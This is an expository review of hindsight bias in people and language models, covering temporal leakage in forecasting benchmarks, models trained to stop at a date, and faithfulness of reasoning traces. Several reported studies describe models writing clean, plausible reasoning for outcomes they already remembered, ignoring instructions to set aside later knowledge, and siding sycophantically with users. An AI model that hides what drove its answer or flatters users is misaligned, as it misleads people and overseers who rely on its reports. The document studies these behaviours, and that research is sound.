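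The flood study suggests that telling people to ignore the outcome does little. They still don't know what they would have judged without it, or how much to adjust their current judgement. Asking them to explain the alternatives works better. In 1988 Hal Arkes and colleagues found that neuropsychologists who knew a patient's diagnosis showed less bias if they first wrote down a reason for each of the possible diagnoses. This exercise makes people work out the rival explanations they would have had to consider if they hadn't known the answer.

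### Records written after the event

People write most accounts of an event after they know how it ended, so hindsight bias can affect what they write. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, which makes it a convenient place to look for this bias. In 2018 Aileen Oeberst, Steffen Nestler and colleagues compared versions from before and after a wide range of events. Most of the articles showed no sign of hindsight bias, but articles about disasters did. Readers who had not known of an event showed hindsight bias after reading a biased article about it. Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst later studied what makes written accounts biased, using 40 real Wikipedia articles and three experiments in which people wrote or edited articles. One candidate was how strongly an event makes people want to make sense of it, which might explain why the articles about disasters were biased.

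*BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for spotting passages in the news that could bias a reader, classifies a retrospective account as fair or biased by whether the writer admits that people were uncertain at the time. Under this criterion, a report can fairly say that analysts disagreed about a policy and that the critics turned out to be right, but not that the policy was obviously going to fail and that "the warning signs were all there".

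Whether a medical record was written before or after the diagnosis can make a large difference to a language model that reads it. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, studied tests in which models diagnose real hospital cases. Test builders usually take the case description from a discharge summary, which a doctor writes after the diagnosis is known, and then remove any mention of the diagnosis.

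The researchers compared three descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients. The first contained roughly the information available when the patient arrived, such as the main complaint, vital signs and earlier illnesses. The second was a summary of the kind benchmarks usually use, and the third was the patient history from the discharge summary. Four fairly small models chose among 50 groups of diagnoses. On average, they were right 25.4% of the time with the arrival information, 39.7% with the benchmark summaries and 45.3% with the discharge histories. The gaps were nearly as large in a second set of patients.

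Deleting diagnostic terms from all three descriptions lowered every score by a few points but left the gaps unchanged. The remaining clues included words like "melena", a medical term for black stools, which points to bleeding in the gut. A patient might have reported this on arrival, or a doctor might have thought it worth writing down only after finding the bleeding. Zhu and colleagues can't tell which, because their records contain no doctor's notes from the time of arrival. They therefore call the gap an upper bound on the effect of hindsight. A text written after the outcome is known can still reflect that outcome even when the answer has been deleted. This is a form of *temporal leakage*, in which outcome information reaches a forecaster who is supposed to know only what people knew earlier.

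Choosing the right facts is a large part of diagnosis. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), models that picked three pieces of evidence with the whole case in view reached 73.5% accuracy, while models that had to request three pieces without seeing the case first reached 33.1%. With twelve requests, accuracy rose to 52.5%, compared with 77.3% for models with the whole case in view. The models never saw the diagnosis, so the difference is not hindsight bias. But it means that a writer who has seen a whole case can make the answer much easier to find by choosing which facts to include, even without calling any warning sign obvious.

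Language models could plausibly pick up hindsight bias from the retrospective writing in their training text, but neither the Wikipedia research nor the medical study tests this conjecture. Testing it would require training similar models on text with and without the bias and comparing them.

### Models told the outcome in the prompt

The easiest test is whether a model's estimates change when a prompt includes the outcome. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias. For each bias, they wrote two versions of a decision problem that differed in the element meant to trigger the bias. They then used GPT-4o to adapt these to 200 management scenarios, with five variations each, for 1,000 tests per bias.

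Each test gives a score between −1 and 1. In its simplest form, the score is the difference between a model's two answers divided by the larger answer, and it is positive when the bias is in the direction usual in people. The average for hindsight bias was 0.33. Individual models ranged from 0.12 for the smallest Llama model to 0.53 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, while random answers scored 0.01. The average can't be converted into percentage points, because on the simple form of the score, answers of 40% and 60% would give 0.33, and so would answers of 20% and 30%. The smallest Llama model's low score is weak evidence that it resists the bias, because it failed to choose an answer in a third of all the tests.

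These models are now old, and more recent ones did not show the same effect in a test closer to Fischhoff's. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible results. An invented example is a man who slips on a ladder and either falls or catches a rung. In one conversation, a model estimated the probability of a result without knowing what had happened. In another, it learned that this result had occurred, but had to ignore that and predict from the situation alone. Jhang did this for both results of every situation.

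OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all gave slightly lower probabilities on average in the second conversation, whereas a bias like that of Fischhoff's students would have raised them. Gemini's estimates dropped by 1.9 percentage points with little reasoning and 4.0 points with more. When Jhang left out the instruction to set the outcome aside, estimates rose by 3.9 points for Sonnet and 0.9 points for Gemini with more reasoning, so these models may overcorrect when told to ignore the outcome. When Gemini with more reasoning gave five weighted estimates instead of a single number, its average shift changed from a 4.0-point drop to a 0.5-point rise.

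This result does not establish that newer models are free of hindsight bias. Jhang planned to test for a rise, so the fall is only an observation, and its cause is unknown. The situations are public and may have been in the models' training data. The result also averages rises and falls, so a model whose answers were 20 points too high on half the situations and 20 points too low on the rest would appear unbiased. In addition, a sentence about a ladder contains little to reinterpret, whereas an account of a war contains many facts that can seem more or less important once the ending is known. Jhang notes that Misaki Matsuura and colleagues found shifts consistent with hindsight bias when they gave models clinical timelines, which are more like Fischhoff's material.

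### The alternatives an outcome brings to mind

Knowing an outcome can also affect which alternatives an explanation rules out. People who ask "why?" rarely say which alternatives they have in mind. Someone who asks why the bank held its rate may want to know why it didn't raise the rate, or why it didn't cut it, and a good answer to one question can be useless for the other.

In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (2026), Besch and Gerstenberg studied how people fill in the alternative that a "why" question leaves unstated, which philosophers call the *foil*. In one of their 15 short scenarios, Sally and Frank are in a hot room, only Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than opening a window. Sally then opens the window. One group of about 50 people judged what could happen next before learning what Sally did. A second group of about the same size learned what she did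 and then judged what could have happened instead. A third group judged which alternative was closest to the event. A fourth read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose what the questioner meant: why Sally and not Frank, why she opened it at all, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning.

The choices of foil correlated at 0.82 with judgements of what could have happened instead, but at only 0.58 with expectations from before the event. This seems a sensible use of the outcome. Once we know that Sally acted, we can guess that she was hot too or wanted to do Frank a favour, and the obvious question is why she chose the less effective method. The experiment did not measure whether anyone exaggerated how foreseeable her choice was, so it isn't evidence of hindsight bias.

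The researchers gave the same tasks to four models, drawing 50 answers per question. Judgements of what could have happened instead accounted for 67% of the variation in people's foils, but 37% for GPT-5.2, 31% for Llama-3.1-70B and 3% for Qwen2.5-7B. In a second analysis, based on individual choices, none of the models' own judgements predicted their foils better than treating all three options as equally likely. GPT-5.2 still chose the most popular human foil in 10 of the 15 scenarios, and Llama did so in 12. A model can therefore often choose the same foil as a person, even though its stated expectations predict that choice poorly. When asking for a predictive explanation, it is safer to name the foil in the question.

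### Asking a model what it would have decided

Fischhoff could only compare students who knew the ending with other students who didn't. With a language model, an experimenter can remove a fact from the prompt and ask the same model the same question. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) uses this method to test whether models can predict how they would have answered without a particular fact.

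The facts in their first experiment were race and gender. They took 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and wrote a version of each for every combination of two genders and four races, for 520 prompts in total. They also wrote a version of each that mentioned neither race nor gender. The model's response to that version is its truly blinded answer.

They measured responses in *logits*, the scores a model gives to possible next words before converting them into probabilities. The difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P(yes)/P(no)). If those are the only two options, a difference of 0 means a 50% chance of "yes", 1 means about 73%, and 3 means about 95%. The table gives the average distance between a model's response and its blinded answer, ignoring direction.

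| What the model had to do | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer normally | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Answer from a redacted version in the same conversation | 7.25 | 3.81 |
| Say what it would have decided without knowing race and gender | 9.24 | 5.46 |

Every instruction meant to remove the information's influence moved the models' answers further from those they gave without the information. Asking directly for the blinded decision moved them furthest. For GPT-4.1, a gap of 3.85 logits multiplies or divides the odds by about 47, and a gap of 9.24 does so by about 10,000. The effect on decisions was probably smaller than these numbers suggest, since a move from 5 logits to 14 only raises the chance of "yes" from 99.3% to almost exactly 100%. Still, the gaps show that the model predicted poorly how it would have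 responded without the information.

The instructions did partly reduce the differences between racial and gender groups, and the redacted version left no significant difference. But a model can treat all groups alike and still be far from its blinded answer, for instance by saying "yes" more readily to everybody. It can also overcorrect. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 normally favoured men by 0.67 logits, but it favoured women by 1.95 logits when asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender.

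Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of themselves, which would see only what they sent. GPT-4.1 used it in 35% of cases when it had to estimate its blinded decision, and in 24% when it had to ignore race and gender. Its messages never explicitly mentioned the person's race or gender, but they sometimes revealed gender through a pronoun. Qwen made more mistakes of this kind, and both models sometimes left out the question.

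To see what would happen if the messages were properly redacted, the researchers supplied conversations in which a blinded copy had already answered such a message. Both models usually adopted the copy's answer. Their responses were then closer to the truly blinded ones than when they answered normally, and no group had a significant advantage. The improvement came from relying on a copy that lacked the information, not from becoming better at imagining not having it.

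A second experiment tested *sycophancy*, the tendency to side with the user. The models read both sides of 60 disputes, with one side marked as the user's. Changing which side was marked shifted GPT-4.1's preference by an average of 9.34 logits in the user's favour. An instruction not to be sycophantic made it favour the other person by 5.94 logits. A blinded copy that didn't know which side was the user's also helped here, but less completely. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. The researchers take this as a sign that the model was sometimes knowingly sycophantic, but a difference of that size could also arise without intent.

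The models in these experiments failed to set aside race, gender and the user's side in a dispute. Nobody told them how an event had turned out, so it is an inference that models would do as badly with outcomes. There is some reason to expect it, because Fischhoff gave his students the same task of reporting what they would have thought without something they now knew. Jhang's much smaller shifts are a reason for caution, although they are averages in which rises and falls cancel out, while Christian and Mazor counted every gap in full.

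The remedy transfers to models more easily than the finding does. To test whether a model's explanation of a rate decision would have predicted it, someone can start a new conversation, leave out the decision, and ask for a probability. The background material has to date from before the meeting, since later accounts can reveal the decision even with the result deleted, as the hospital records did. The model also must not have learned about the decision in training, because starting a new conversation doesn't remove that knowledge.

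## Outcomes a model has learned in training

A model may have learned an event's outcome in training even when the prompt omits it, and its explanation may not mention this. In *Fake Date Tests*, for example, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) told Kimi-K2, a Chinese model from 2025, that the date was 15 May 2005. They gave it figures for US economic growth (3.6%), inflation (3.5%) and the Federal Reserve's interest rate (3.0%), told it to use no other knowledge from after May 2002, and asked what the rate would be a year later. Kimi-K2 predicted 5.0%, which was the actual rate on 15 May 2006. Its explanation was that inflation was about a point too high, that the Fed usually raised rates in quarter-point steps, and that a step at each of the next eight meetings would bring the rate to 5.0%.

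An economist could have written that explanation in 2005, since it cites the Fed's behaviour in the 1990s and nothing later than the figures in the prompt. But Kimi-K2's training text almost certainly covered what the Fed did next, and we can't tell from the forecast or the explanation whether the model used that information.

### Why an instruction leaves the outcome in place

A prompt changes the text a model reads but not its *parameters*, the internal numbers set in training that process the text. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) illustrates the difference with a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might classify the article as optimistic, while a model whose training text also covers the 2008 financial crisis might classify it as negative. Knowledge of the crisis can affect the second model's answer even if the model doesn't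 recall it in words.

The outcome can influence an explanation in the same way. A model trained on reports of eight rate rises in a row will probably assign a higher probability to reasons for raising rates. It can then select reasons that lead to the outcome without ever stating it. Similarly, the ending Fischhoff's students had heard changed which facts they thought mattered.

One way to test whether a model has learned an outcome is to ask for it without giving the model other information to predict it from. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* gave Llama-3.3-70B a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day, with "unknown" as a third option. The paper calls the total probability of "up" and "down" the model's *lookahead propensity*. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the day after the company announced a government loan to make drug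 ingredients, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. On average, the propensity was well above zero for the years in the training data and fell almost to zero for the year after the model's December 2023 cutoff.

The researchers then gave the model news headlines and used its reactions to predict the next day's share prices. The predictions were more accurate for companies and dates with a high propensity. This advantage disappeared in 2024, which suggests that the model had also been using remembered outcomes.

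Telling a model to ignore what it has learned does not reliably stop it from using that information. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and forecast whether economic growth would exceed 2.5% in each quarter. It was right 97.6% of the time before 2010 and 98.0% of the time after. Beyond its actual training cutoff of October 2023, its accuracy was 40%, although at most about eight such quarters had passed when the paper came out. A drop in accuracy after 2010 would not have proved that the instruction worked, because a model can imitate a less accurate forecaster even when it can still recall the outcomes.

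Removing names and dates from the input is not a reliable solution. GPT-4o read a transcript of a company's call with investors in which placeholders replaced every name, number, place and date. The remaining text mentioned production delays, order backlogs and design centres, and the model correctly named the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. It also identified the company in every anonymized call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

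### Simulated and true ignorance

A model is in *simulated ignorance* when it answers as if it did not know something it knows, and in *true ignorance* when it has had no access to the outcome. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated ignorance can substitute for true ignorance by giving nine models resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Of these questions, 201 resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, in April 2024, and 276 resolved after the latest, in January 2025. The paper gives the total as both 470 and 477, but these counts add up to 477.

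The experiment had a two-by-two design. Models either answered directly or reasoned first, and received either no instruction about dates or an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Each model answered each question three times under each condition, and the researchers averaged the forecasts. They argued that if the instruction produced real ignorance, the models should do equally well on the earlier and later questions.

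The models did much better on the earlier questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the training text contains more about elections and wars than about company figures. Reasoning before answering made little further difference once the models had the instruction.

Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o check the reasoning traces for information that became available only after the permitted date. About 98% of the traces contained none, and human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 94% of a sample of 36. Three of the nine models had extra training that rewarded correct answers reached by long reasoning. Their traces were slightly cleaner than the other six models' traces (98.8% against 98.2%), but their gap was larger, at 0.086 against 0.064 for direct answers and 0.097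 against 0.067 when they reasoned first. The paper concludes that the models often wrote plausible reasons for outcomes they already knew.

Its individual examples are less convincing than that summary. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' ratifications, so it used the forbidden knowledge openly rather than hiding it behind a clean trace. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance to a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024 because such ceasefires are rare, but someone who knew nothing about 2023 could have given the same forecast for the same reason.

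An example meant to show true ignorance is also doubtful. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 45% chance to a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by 1 January 2025, citing a report from 25 November 2024 that a deal was close. The paper lists this model's cutoff as January 2025, so its training data may have included the outcome. The trace also contains news from almost two years after the permitted date.

An obvious objection is that the later questions may simply have been harder. Li and colleagues offer three replies.

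- Metaculus users, judged by their forecasts in each question's first two weeks, scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones. The models averaged 0.11 and 0.24.
- On the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. Those questions fell before DeepSeek's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. On questions that neither model could have learned about, their scores were similar, at 0.23 and 0.21.
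- Each of these two models became suddenly worse at its own cutoff. GPT-5.1's score rose by about 0.13 at September 2024 and DeepSeek's by about 0.17 at January 2025.

These checks make it unlikely that difficulty alone explains the gap. They do not show that the models had learned the outcomes in training, because a training cutoff also limits the background information a model can legitimately use.

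### Recency and leakage

*Recency* is the legitimate advantage a model has in predicting events that happen soon after its training text ends. If the text ends in June, it will cover the candidates, campaign and polls for a July election. It will contain much less about an election the following March, whose candidates may not have declared yet. The model should therefore predict the July election more accurately, although it has seen neither result.

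Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that a model can do better on earlier questions because they are closer to its training cutoff, though researchers usually take this pattern as a sign of leaked outcomes. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the models could have memorized an answer if the developers' cutoff dates are right. When they split each model's questions at the middle date, four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to human forecasters.

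They also prove that no amount of ordinary test data can separate the two effects. Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.13 on questions from before its cutoff. Its background knowledge may have been good enough to earn that score without remembered outcomes. Or it may have been good enough only for a score of 0.25, which remembered outcomes improved by 0.12. Both accounts imply the same forecasts and outcomes, so a thousand more questions would measure the 0.13 more precisely without showing how much leakage contributed. Since a Brier score can't exceed 1, leakage could in principle have improved the score by anywhere from 0 to 0.87.

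The theorem also implies that a model may be using leaked outcomes even if it does equally well on questions from before and after its cutoff. The leaked outcomes could be making up for some other disadvantage on the earlier questions.

### How a little leakage improves a score

A model needn't remember an outcome with certainty to benefit a great deal. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information pulls a forecast part of the way from what the model would honestly have said, *h*, towards the outcome, *o*. If *w* is the fraction of the distance covered, the forecast becomes

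*p* = (1 − *w*) × *h* + *w* × *o*.

The remaining error is (1 − *w*) times the honest error, so the Brier score is (1 − *w*)² × *b*₀, where *b*₀ = (*h* − *o*)² is the honest score. The improvement over the honest score is *b*₀ × *w*(2 − *w*).

Take an event that happens, and to which the model would honestly have given a 40% chance.

| Pull towards the outcome (*w*) | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the possible gain |
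|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

The score for the 70% forecast already includes three quarters of the possible gain from knowing the answer, even though the forecast looks like a sensible, hedged judgement and a model could easily write an explanation to match. The formula also implies that leakage helps most when the outcome is surprising. If the forecast without leakage had been 90%, its score would have been 0.01, and even perfect memory could have improved it by only 0.01. Leakage could therefore have contributed most on the events where a model's apparent foresight looks most impressive.

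To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie gave two copies of a Qwen model further training on the same 95 million tokens, except that news-style documents about forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. A single document with the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, sixteen by about 0.04, and sixty-four by 0.063. The formula predicted the gains fairly well but overestimated them on the hardest questions, where the model used less of what it had read.

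### Measuring leakage with outside information

The theorem rules out measuring leakage from a single model's scores alone, so any solution must also use something else. Zhang and Stadie propose two such solutions.

The first method is a form of *regression discontinuity* that uses the exact cutoff date. Background knowledge should fade gradually as events move further from the training data, whereas memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. A smooth decline in accuracy is therefore compatible with fading background knowledge, while a sudden jump in error at the cutoff indicates leakage. The method measures leakage only near the cutoff, and can miss some even there because the training text may contain little about the last events before that date.

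The other solution compares the model with a *control model* that can't have learned any of the outcomes but gains as much from recent background. Suppose the tested model's score worsens by 0.08 from earlier to later questions, while the control's worsens by 0.05. The estimated leakage is the difference, 0.03. This estimate depends heavily on the choice of control. When Zhang and Stadie used the old GPT-3.5-Turbo as the control for a much newer Qwen model, the estimate rose to 0.055, because a weak control gains too little from recent background. With GPT-5 as the control, they found no significant leakage.

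When applied to the pair of Qwen copies, the jump method dated the planted leakage correctly but overstated its size. The jump was 0.052, while the average gain per question was 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the copy trained on them learned to favour "no", which made it worse on questions after the boundary. Part of the jump came from this decline rather than from memorized answers.

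Among commercial models, Zhang and Stadie found a clear jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff when they compared it with live forecasts that earlier OpenAI models had made. When they compared four leading models, including GPT-5.5, with models from other companies, none showed a significant jump at its own cutoff. The tests could generally detect only leakage of about 0.05 to 0.11 or more, so the other models could still have smaller amounts, and the formula suggests that small amounts of memory are enough to matter.

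### What the original gap still shows

The models had richer background for the earlier questions than for the later ones, which must explain some of the gap, so the 52% that Li and colleagues report does not measure the share of leakage that survives an instruction. Most of this background dated from after January 2023, so using it violated the instruction, but that is different from knowing the answer.

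The design would also probably produce some gap even if the instruction worked. A model using only what people knew on 1 January 2023 would have had to forecast at most about 15 months ahead for the earlier questions and more than two years ahead for the later ones, so it would probably have done worse on the later ones. The comparison with Metaculus users doesn't remove this problem, because they had current news when they answered each set.

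The late-2024 comparison holds the questions constant, which controls well for difficulty but poorly for recency. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data included several more months of news than GPT-5.1's, including news about the events in the questions, so DeepSeek should have done better even if its data had not included the outcomes. The jumps at each model's own cutoff are stronger evidence, since the effect of recency should fade gradually. They are also larger than most of the effects that Zhang and Stadie's tests could have missed in other models. Still, they come from quarterly averages for two models, without a control, and the paper gives DeepSeek's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another.

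The finding about reasoning-trained models is the weakest. It rests on a comparison of three models with six, and more capable models may make better use of recent background. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra training teaches models to build innocent-looking arguments for remembered answers. A difference of 0.022 in the gap can't establish this, though they may be right.

Their warning about clean traces still holds in a modest form. A check for forbidden references can catch a model only if it cites a later event, so it misses a model that lets the event influence its choice of arguments without mentioning it. A clean trace is therefore poor evidence that the model did not know the outcome, whether or not most of the traces in this study concealed anything. They are also right that an instruction to forget should not be the only safeguard when someone uses past events to measure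 a model's foresight.

### Explanations that follow the date

Changing the date on a set of facts shows more directly what an explanation depends on. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave 15 models from seven companies monthly snapshots of the US economy, using only figures published by that time, and asked for eight investment hypotheses per snapshot, each with a predicted direction. Some versions included the real date, some removed it and other text that would reveal it, and some gave a date five and a half years off, so that figures from a calm period might appear under the date of the 2008 financial crisis.

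Jia measured how much more often language models predicted falling markets in 11 crisis months than in 36 months from calm years. Adding the date to otherwise identical figures significantly widened this difference in all six models from 2026 and four of the five from 2025, but in none of the three 2024 models that allowed a usable test. The date widened it by 19.3 percentage points for Qwen3.6-27B, although that model could name the right year from the figures alone only 9% of the time.

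When given a false date, the models fitted their explanations to it, presenting a story about 2008 as an interpretation of figures from another year. The effect was largest in Claude Haiku 4.5, whose crisis pattern was 49.5 points stronger when Jia sorted its predictions by the false dates than by the true ones. In the most affected models, 86–100% of the answers mentioned the false year, and up to 77% referred to recognizable events from the false period. References to the true year were rare.

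The result undermines explanations supposedly based on the figures, but it doesn't prove that the models used hindsight. An analyst in late 2008 would have known that banks were failing, even if the snapshot didn't mention it, and could properly have used the date as a reminder. Jia acknowledges that the effect does not have to involve recalling the outcome, and reports that in the four models examined, the effect was not generally larger for dates whose outcomes a model recalled well. The date can prompt a model to draw on anything it associates with the period, including facts that people learned only later as well as those known at the time.

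In their main experiment, Eliseev and Seleznev gave three models the same economic figures twice, once with the true date and once dated February 2030. Both times, they told the models not to use knowledge from the three years before the true date or any time after it. A model that followed these instructions should have given the same range of forecasts both times. Across 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 answers per version, all three models' forecasts for interest rates, inflation and growth differed between the two versions. Eliseev and Seleznev warn that a model might respond to a date for reasons unrelated to hindsight. When they checked this by comparing different future dates, the forecasts mostly changed much less.

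Jia also found that developers' cutoff dates can be misleading. Five of the seven models with official dates stopped recalling market outcomes three to eight months before those dates. GPT-5.5's recall ended in June 2025, six months before the cutoff at which Zhang and Stadie found their jump. This gap makes the jump harder to interpret, although a model may stop recalling monthly market moves before it stops benefiting from other news.

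### Models that stop at a date

Researchers can avoid asking a model to forget by training it only on text from before a chosen date. If the dating is right, the model is truly ignorant of everything later, and an explanation it gives can't have borrowed from the outcome. (*FinCutBench* (2026) also lists attempts to suppress later knowledge while a model writes its answer, but these leave the knowledge in the parameters.)

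In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, including books, parliamentary debates and court records. To keep modern ideas out of its later training as an assistant, they built the example answers from the vocabulary of old documents. They also measured the probability the model assigned to short descriptions of historical events. This probability began to fall for events around the 1913 cutoff and stayed lower for later events, while the probability assigned by a modern Llama model remained roughly flat.

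Some later text still got into the training data, and TypewriterLM had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to journals that began before 1913. Library records dated some volumes of these journals to the year the series started, so later volumes were included by mistake. In a test, the best version of the model correctly recalled 0.1% of events from after its cutoff, but only 6.2% of events from before it. Because recall was low even for the earlier events, the model could have absorbed more later material than the test revealed.

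It also lost a good deal of ability. On a test of choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, where guessing gives 25%, TypewriterLM scored 36.1% and Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, scored 65.9%. Some of the difference was due to style. On scenes rewritten in older prose, TypewriterLM rose to 40.0% and Qwen fell to 54.0%, which still left a gap of 14 percentage points.

Models with more recent cutoffs face the same trade-off. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series of models with a separate cutoff for each year from 1999 to 2024. When asked to complete a list of US presidents, no version correctly named the winner of an election after its cutoff. But the models also missed some presidents they should have known, which weakens the test. The 2015 version, for example, named George W. Bush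 instead of Barack Obama as the winner of the 2008 election. In a comparison of instruction following, an automatic judge preferred the ChronoGPT versions to a small Qwen chat model only 12.6% to 16.8% of the time. The Qwen model had trained on about 31 times as much text.

Even a weak model can set a lower bound on real predictive ability if it could not have learned the outcomes. He et al. used models to trade on company news and compared their returns, adjusted for volatility. ChronoGPT scored 0.95, against 1.76 for a larger model that might have learned the outcomes. They infer that at least 54% of the apparent ability to predict returns from news was real. The rest could be leakage, the larger model's greater skill, or both. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares models of the same size, 1.3 billion parameters, with different annual cutoffs. Allowing later knowledge earned a significant premium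 of 0.264 percentage points for each standard deviation of the trading signal. Differences in skill are a less likely cause here, although more recent background knowledge could still account for part of the premium.

Producing a good explanation may require more of a model than producing a trading signal. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931, ranked first on the probability it assigned to authentic answers relative to false or anachronistic ones. When the models wrote their own answers, the instruction-trained version of Talkie-1930 scored 32.9 out of 100 for passages that suited a particular writer and setting, and 22.6 for knowledge and inference. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4 and 96.1.

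GPT-6 Astra was also very good at imitating period style. A program trained to date historical prose missed the intended date of its answers by about four years on average. The model's training had fully covered the following century, which is another reason not to take a period-sounding explanation as a sign that the writer didn't know what came next. The test doesn't cover forecasting, but it suggests how much someone would currently lose by asking Talkie-1930 for an explanation instead of a modern model.

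An outcome can be truly unknown to today's strongest models only if the event happened after their training ended. Even then, a search engine that returns pages published later, or a set of questions chosen with the results in mind, can leak information about the outcome.

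## Rationalization of a model's own answers

A model's reasoning trace may be a post-hoc rationalization even when it precedes the stated answer, because the model may have settled on that answer before writing any reasoning. Researchers can withhold an election result from a model by training it only on text from before the vote, but they have no similar way to withhold an answer that the model produces itself.

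### Depending on a trace and being explained by it

Suppose a model writes that growth is soft and inflation is easing, and then answers that the central bank will hold its interest rate. This reasoning trace has *causal faithfulness* if the answer depends on it, so that the model would have answered differently had the trace said growth was strong. *Explanatory faithfulness* means that the trace correctly describes what decided the answer. If the model predicted a hold because the user had mentioned a large mortgage and hoped for one, the trace would be a poor explanation.

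*LIFT* (2025) measures causal faithfulness by replacing one step of a trace with a counterfactual statement and recording how far the log-probability of the original answer falls. A drop in probability from 0.9 to 0.3 gives a score of ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1, and no change gives a score of 0. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests explanations that a model gives after deciding. It changes something in the prompt, then checks whether the change altered the decision and whether the explanation mentions it. A faithful explanation should mention the change if and only if it altered the decision.

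An answer can't depend on an explanation that the model writes afterwards, but the explanation can still be accurate. If the growth figures decided the answer, and the model says so when the user asks, its explanation is true. Even when a model writes a trace before answering, it might have given the same answer without the trace. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) therefore separates experiments that alter a trace before the model decides from tests of an explanation given for a fixed answer.

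The answer may also depend on a trace that explains it badly. The remark about the mortgage might lead the model to list only reasons for a hold, and the answer might then follow from that list. Editing the list would change the answer, but someone reading the list would not learn about the mortgage. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) counts reasoning as unfaithful when information passes from the prompt to the answer without going through the trace. One of its measures tests whether the prompt helps predict the answer once the trace is known. The mortgage example could pass that test, because the remark affects the answer only through the choice of reasons.

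*Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) measures explanatory faithfulness on a large scale by inserting random adjectives and adverbs into questions. It records whether each inserted word changes a model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentions the word, then calculates the correlation between the two. If 100 of 1,000 inserted words change the answer, and the explanations mention 60 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900, the correlation is about 0.42. A model that copied the whole question into its explanation would mention every inserted word, whether or not it changed the answer, so this measure would not rate its explanations as faithful.

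Siegel and colleagues tested 62 models with up to 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally scored higher. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models mentioned more of the words that affected their answers and fewer of those that didn't, even when they explained their answers only after giving them. So explanations given afterwards can carry information about what affected an answer. But the models may not have got this information by examining their own computation. Siegel and colleagues point out that if the same things influence people and models, a model can score well just by writing what a person would find plausible.

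### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made a similar point about people. In one of their studies, passers-by compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that position could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their judgements using general ideas about what influences people. Such explanations are correct when the real cause is a plausible one, but position is not a plausible reason to prefer a pair of stockings.

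This kind of error may be useful. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes rationalization as working out the beliefs and desires that would have made a past action rational, and then often adopting them. An infant who pulls back from a drop does so by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. If the infant then concludes that they are, it has invented a reason for what it did but gained a true belief. Cushman argues that instincts, habits and social norms contain much useful information, and that rationalization lets people reason with it. But rationalization can also go wrong. In one experiment Cushman cites, people tricked into thinking they had chosen a holiday in Greece over one in Thailand came to like Greece more.

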